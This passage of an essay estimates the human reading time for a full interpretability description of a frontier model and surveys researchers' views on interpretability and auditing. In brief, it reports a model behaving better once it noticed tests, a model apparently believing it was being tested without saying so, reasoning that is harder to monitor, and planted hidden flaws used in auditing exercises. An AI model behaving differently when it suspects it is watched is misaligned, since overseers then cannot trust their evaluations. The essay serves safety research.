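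Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that this is a serious problem for safety, but it also affects their own proposal to start from broad patterns of activity across many neurons, which is an even coarser summary. They answer that developers can test and adjust a model's behaviour directly without a full explanation. That may be enough for faults that a test can reveal. But if a fault appears only on inputs nobody has thought to try, a short description helps only if its writer had already found the exception.

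## Reading time for a description of a whole frontier model

A person who doesn't trust a summary to include the exceptions could, in principle, read the full description. Nobody has written one for a frontier model, but the estimates of features and stored bits suggest how long it would be. Dividing that length by a normal reading speed gives a reading time.

### Words divided by reading speed

Adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute, according to psychologist Marc Brysbaert's 2019 analysis of 190 studies, cited in *Does reading speed matter?* by SCOPE, an education website connected with UNESCO. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words per minute, and researchers long believed the average was 300. *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate* (Brysbaert and Vantieghem, 2023) reports a median of 235 for 94 Dutch speakers reading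 short texts of newspaper difficulty, with a range of 129 to 878. The fastest reader may have been skimming, since SCOPE gives 800 as the highest speed anyone has reliably reached in English with comprehension, in a laboratory where words were flashed one at a time in the same spot.

At 238 words per minute, a person reads 14,280 words in an hour and about 28.6 million in a person-year, so

person-years = number of words ÷ 28.6 million

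The table allows 20 words for each feature's label and, where it includes connections, ten words for each connection (own calculations).

| Description | Words | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the 12 million live features in one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet | 240 million | 8 |
| Labels for the 30 million features in Claude 3.5 Haiku's largest transcoder | 600 million | 21 |
| Labels for 1 billion features | 20 billion | 700 |
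| Labels for 1 billion features, with ten connections each | 120 billion | 4,200 |
| Everything a trillion-parameter model stores, as dense text | 200 billion | 7,000 |

The billion comes from the frequency rule for dictionaries, and the 200 billion words from measurements of how many bits a parameter stores.

A career of 40 years at 2,000 hours a year is 80,000 hours, enough to read about 57 million labels. One person could read all 34 million entries in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, including the dead ones, in about 24 years. The billion-entry list would take between 17 and 18 careers (own calculations).

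### Which assumption matters most

The next table starts from the 700 person-years for a billion labels and changes one assumption at a time (own calculations).

| Assumption | Range | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features | 12 million to 1 trillion | 8 to 700,000 |
| Connections described per feature | none to 100 | 700 to 36,000 |
| Words per label | 5 to 50 | 175 to 1,750 |
| Reading speed in words per minute | 300 to 175 | 560 to 950 |

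The number of features affects the reading time most, and it is also one of the least certain of the four figures. Reading speed is the only one that anybody has measured well, but it has little effect on the total. Even at a sustained 800 words per minute, reading the billion labels would take more than 200 person-years (own calculation).

A limit of 100 connections may be far too low. At ten words each, the 3 to 16 trillion connections extrapolated from Turner, Wu and Batson's one-layer model would take 1 to 6 million person-years to read (own calculation). This rough estimate suggests that most of the reading would be about how the parts are connected.

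The parts list might also be much shorter than a billion entries. Cammarata argues that a network's own neurons are its natural units and reports finding them legible in models with up to trillions of parameters. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) say neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely. Their evidence for sparseness, according to testingthewaters's summary, is that deleting the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%.

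Neurons are easy to count. In the design that Tigges and colleagues studied, each neuron has two sets of input weights and one set of output weights, each with one weight per dimension of the residual stream. With 8,192 dimensions, each neuron has about 24,600 weights, so a model with a trillion parameters can have at most 41 million neurons. Reading a 20-word label for each would take 28 person-years, well within a single career. Adding ten connections per neuron would raise the total to about 170 person-years (own calculations).

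That would be a great improvement on 700 or 4,200, if neurons are good units throughout a frontier model. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary, and testingthewaters points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether these methods work on closed models. A list of neurons also omits attention, and ten connections may not be enough to describe a unit with 24,600 weights.

### Why it would take longer in practice

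Nobody has timed people reading feature labels, but they probably read them more slowly than 238 words per minute. People read fiction a little faster than non-fiction because fiction has shorter words on average, and SCOPE reports that words take longer to read in languages that pack more information into each one. Feature labels also pack a lot into each word. For example, "Mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" has no filler, and the next label might be about something unrelated, such as closing brackets.

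Difficult text also puts a load on memory. Brysbaert and Vantieghem describe research by Alan Baddeley and colleagues, who concluded that readers can usually understand short phrases without silently pronouncing the words. Readers use this inner speech when they have a lot to remember, as with a difficult text, because it helps them keep the words in order. This is only indirect evidence that people read technical text more slowly.

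Language models would write most of the labels, which may make the description slower to read. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand? (2026)* finds that many frontier models write grammatical English that people rarely use and find hard to follow. It suggests that training for coding and mathematics doesn't shape language the way needing to be understood by a human listener does.

Writing more densely may therefore save less time than it seems to. The 200 billion words in the first table are denser than ordinary English. The same information in ordinary English would take 10,000 to 21,000 person-years to read, and the dense version would take just as long if readers slow down in proportion to density (own calculation).

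The reading-time estimate depends most on what counts as reading. At 238 words per minute, a 20-word label takes five seconds to read. People who annotated graphs by hand spent about two minutes or more on each feature, at least 24 times as long (own calculation).

A reader who knew every label would still not know how the parts work together. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment (2026)* describes how circuits combine and interfere as significantly harder to understand than the individual circuits. Someone who had read the labels "Texas" and "say Austin" would not know that Claude 3.5 Haiku can also get from "Dallas" to "Austin" directly. They might not even remember both labels, because an average reader gets through about 5,700 labels in an eight-hour day (own calculation) and could read "Texas" in the first year of a career and "say Austin" in the thirtieth.

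### Sharing the work before the next model arrives

A large team could finish quickly. Three months is 500 working hours, so the number of readers needed is four times the number of person-years (own calculations):

| Description | Readers needed to finish in three months |
|---|---|
| 12 million labels | 34 |
| 1 billion labels | 2,800 |
| 1 billion labels, with ten connections each | 16,800 |
| 200 billion words | 28,000 |

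At an assumed $100,000 per person-year, reading the billion labels would cost about $70 million (own calculation). A leading AI company could afford that, so the cost probably wouldn't prevent it.

The three-month deadline is an assumption about how soon a developer replaces its best model. The interval varies, but it is short compared with the time a reading project would take. In May 2026 Anthropic published interpretability results from its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, and by early December Lindsey was comparing Claude Mythos 5.2 with earlier Claude models. With a one-year deadline, the project would need 700 readers instead of 2,800.

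Whether the team would have to start again depends on how much the new model shares with the old one. *Explainability of Large Language Models (2025)* argues that most frontier models differ in training data and design, so each needs its own analysis. A version made by further training the same model should be easier to analyse. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared neurons in open models before and after such training and found that the training reuses functions the neurons already had. If only 5% of a billion entries changed, reading the new ones would take 35 person-years (own calculation; the 5% is invented). But someone would first need a reliable way to tell which entries had changed.

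Splitting the labels among a team of 2,800 would make it harder to see how features work together. Each member would read about 357,000 labels. If the labels were assigned at random, any two features that matter in combination would have only a 1 in 2,800 chance of going to the same reader (own calculations). For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's "can't answer" features make sense only together with the features for familiar names that suppress them. Giving each reader a cluster of related features would help, but only if the team already knew which features were related.

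Readers could also summarize their shares for an editor, but the team would then be relying on summaries, which reading everything was supposed to avoid. If everyone wrote a 500-word page, one editor could read all 2,800 pages in about 98 hours. Each page would condense 7 million words by a factor of about 14,000 (own calculations), and its writer would decide what to leave out without having seen the other 2,799 shares. The editor might never see a detail that looks routine in one share but alarming next to a detail from another.

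### Large code bases and Wikipedia

People already depend on texts of this size that nobody has read in full. The Linux kernel, the core of the most widely used open operating system, has roughly 40 million lines of code. If each line has five words and code reads as fast as prose, reading it would take about 7 person-years, a little less than reading the 12 million Sonnet labels. Google's shared code base had about 2 billion lines in 2015, which would take 350 person-years to read at the same rate. English Wikipedia has roughly 5 billion words and would take 175 person-years. A billion labels would contain about as many words as Allen-Zhu and Li estimate for English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined (own calculations of reading times).

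A billion-entry list is not absurdly long compared with other things that organisations maintain. Operating systems and Wikipedia are manageable because people wrote them in pieces. An engineer can usually change one module of an operating system after reading that module and the rules for how it communicates with other modules. Wikipedia's articles are even more independent, and a mistake in one doesn't alter another. Whoever wrote each part also understood it at the time.

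Neither advantage applies to a language model. Its features share one residual stream, with no agreed boundaries on how they can affect each other, and no engineer designed them. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei repeats Chris Olah's saying that such systems are grown more than they are built. Readers can miss a serious fault even in code that people wrote. The Heartbleed bug, which let attackers read private data from web servers, was in a widely used open-source library for about two years before anyone reported it.

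### What researchers expect from a full account

Few researchers seem to expect anyone to understand a whole frontier model all at once, but researchers disagree about whether full understanding is still worth aiming for.

Amodei's long-term goal is a "brain scan" for models, a check-up that would probably catch a wide range of problems, such as tendencies to deceive or seek power and weaknesses that attackers could exploit. He compares it to a doctor ordering an MRI, prescribing treatment and scanning again. In 2025 he bet strongly that interpretability would reach this goal within five to ten years. He also wrote that there was still a gap between knowing all of a model's concepts and circuits and getting practical value from that knowledge. A scan only has to check reliably for a limited number of things, so the 700 or 7,000 person-years needed to read a full description don't count against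 it.

Leo Gao of OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity, defends the more ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares working without mechanistic understanding to fixing a program by printing a few values at a time. Each printout reveals little and can easily mislead, whereas with a proper debugger the programmer soon sees how many assumptions were wrong. He also expects real understanding to carry over to future systems that differ from today's, while methods that only seem to work may fail on them without warning.

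Gao accepts that full understanding might be impossible. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of an explanation that he and his colleagues can think of, so they measure progress with weaker tests. He points to a well-known circuit from 2022 that needed more than two dozen whole attention heads to explain a simple behaviour. His group's sparse models handle behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels (a head has 64 channels). He is next aiming for a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, from 2018, and thinks its recurring patterns would make larger models easier to explain. The reading times above assume that every entry needs separate attention, so they are too high if Gao is right about recurring patterns.

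One reply to Gao's post argues that the goal may be out of reach. Nobody could answer arbitrary questions about a model from memory, because the model contains so much of the world's detail. Looking up the relevant parts for each question would not make the answer certain, because hidden structure elsewhere in the model could overturn it, and ruling that out brings back all the detail. Even good arguments short of proof are difficult, because some parts of a network compensate when researchers switch others off. The commenter still wants the ambitious work to continue as part of a wider range of research. This seems the best statement of the problem, because better tools might reduce reading times, but ruling out hidden structure requires covering the whole model in some way, however fast anyone reads.

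Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up complete reverse engineering as its main goal in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). Neel Nanda and his co-authors had been disappointed by progress, their own included. They list several obstacles:

- superposition, especially when it spreads over several layers
- dictionary errors that show no sign of going away
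- the same compensation between parts, which muddies experiments
- the growing use of tools and long exchanges, which makes the computation to be explained more complicated

Their case involves size only indirectly, through the remark that most techniques struggle with the behaviours that matter today, which involve large models and long chains of reasoning. They don't base the case on a count of features or hours, and they don't rule out that the ambitious approach could work with more time.

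Simpler methods had also started to produce results. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, its rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at noticing tests. Researchers took the difference in the model's activity between contrasting prompts, such as one that describes a test and one that describes a real user, and subtracted it from the model's activity. The measured rate rose to about 8%. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that near-complete understanding had contributed nothing to this success.

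A year later, Lindsey gave three reasons for the Anthropic team's own shift. All three concern urgency, and none depends on how long a full description would be. The first is that developers need interpretability now, to catch misaligned behaviour and predict the effects of training. The second is that models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may reveal less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The third is that incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and systems, have created a need for investigators who can find out why a model acted as it did.

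### Looking things up

People could look up specific entries in a description of a model, as they do in an encyclopedia, instead of reading all of it. If a search returns 500 labels, reading them takes about 42 minutes. Reading the results of a thousand such searches takes about 700 hours, or a third of a person-year (own calculations).

Shone and Dunlap use either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to pick out neurons for a topic from automated descriptions, example passages and similar evidence, so no one has to read the rest of the list. Neurons chosen this way usually detected harmful text better than searching for keywords, though less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in open models.

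Other tools write a description only when someone asks for it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a piece of the model's activity in words and another copy to rebuild the activity from those words. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers confirmed the findings with independent methods, which was necessary because the training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations.

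*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability (2025)* goes further and proposes that models should teach people the concepts they use, including ones that humans don't yet have. This is difficult because the model doing the teaching is also the one being investigated. The *Automated interp Research Agenda (2026)* cautions that explanations written by models are not reliable proxies for what happens inside them and calls for checking the mechanisms themselves.

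Looking things up is fairly safe when the search finds a feature, because the user can test the result by switching that feature off. An empty result is much harder to interpret. The largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary had features for about 60% of London's boroughs. Suppose an index covers dangerous concepts equally well and 90% of its labels are good enough for a search to find them. A search would then miss 46% of the dangerous concepts in the model. An auditor who initially put the chance of a hidden trigger at 10% would still have to put it at about 5% after finding nothing. With 99% coverage and 99% findable labels, that estimate would drop to about 0.2% (own calculations).

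So to rely on an empty result, the auditor needs to know how often the index misses the kind of thing they are looking for. Doctors know this for a medical scan because they can compare its results with what they later learn about the patients. The nearest equivalent for AI is to plant a problem in a model and see who finds it. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team gave a model a hidden flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole, and several other teams looked for it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Repeating this many times would give a miss rate for planted flaws, but flaws that arise on their own in training may be harder to find. The auditor must also think to look for them.
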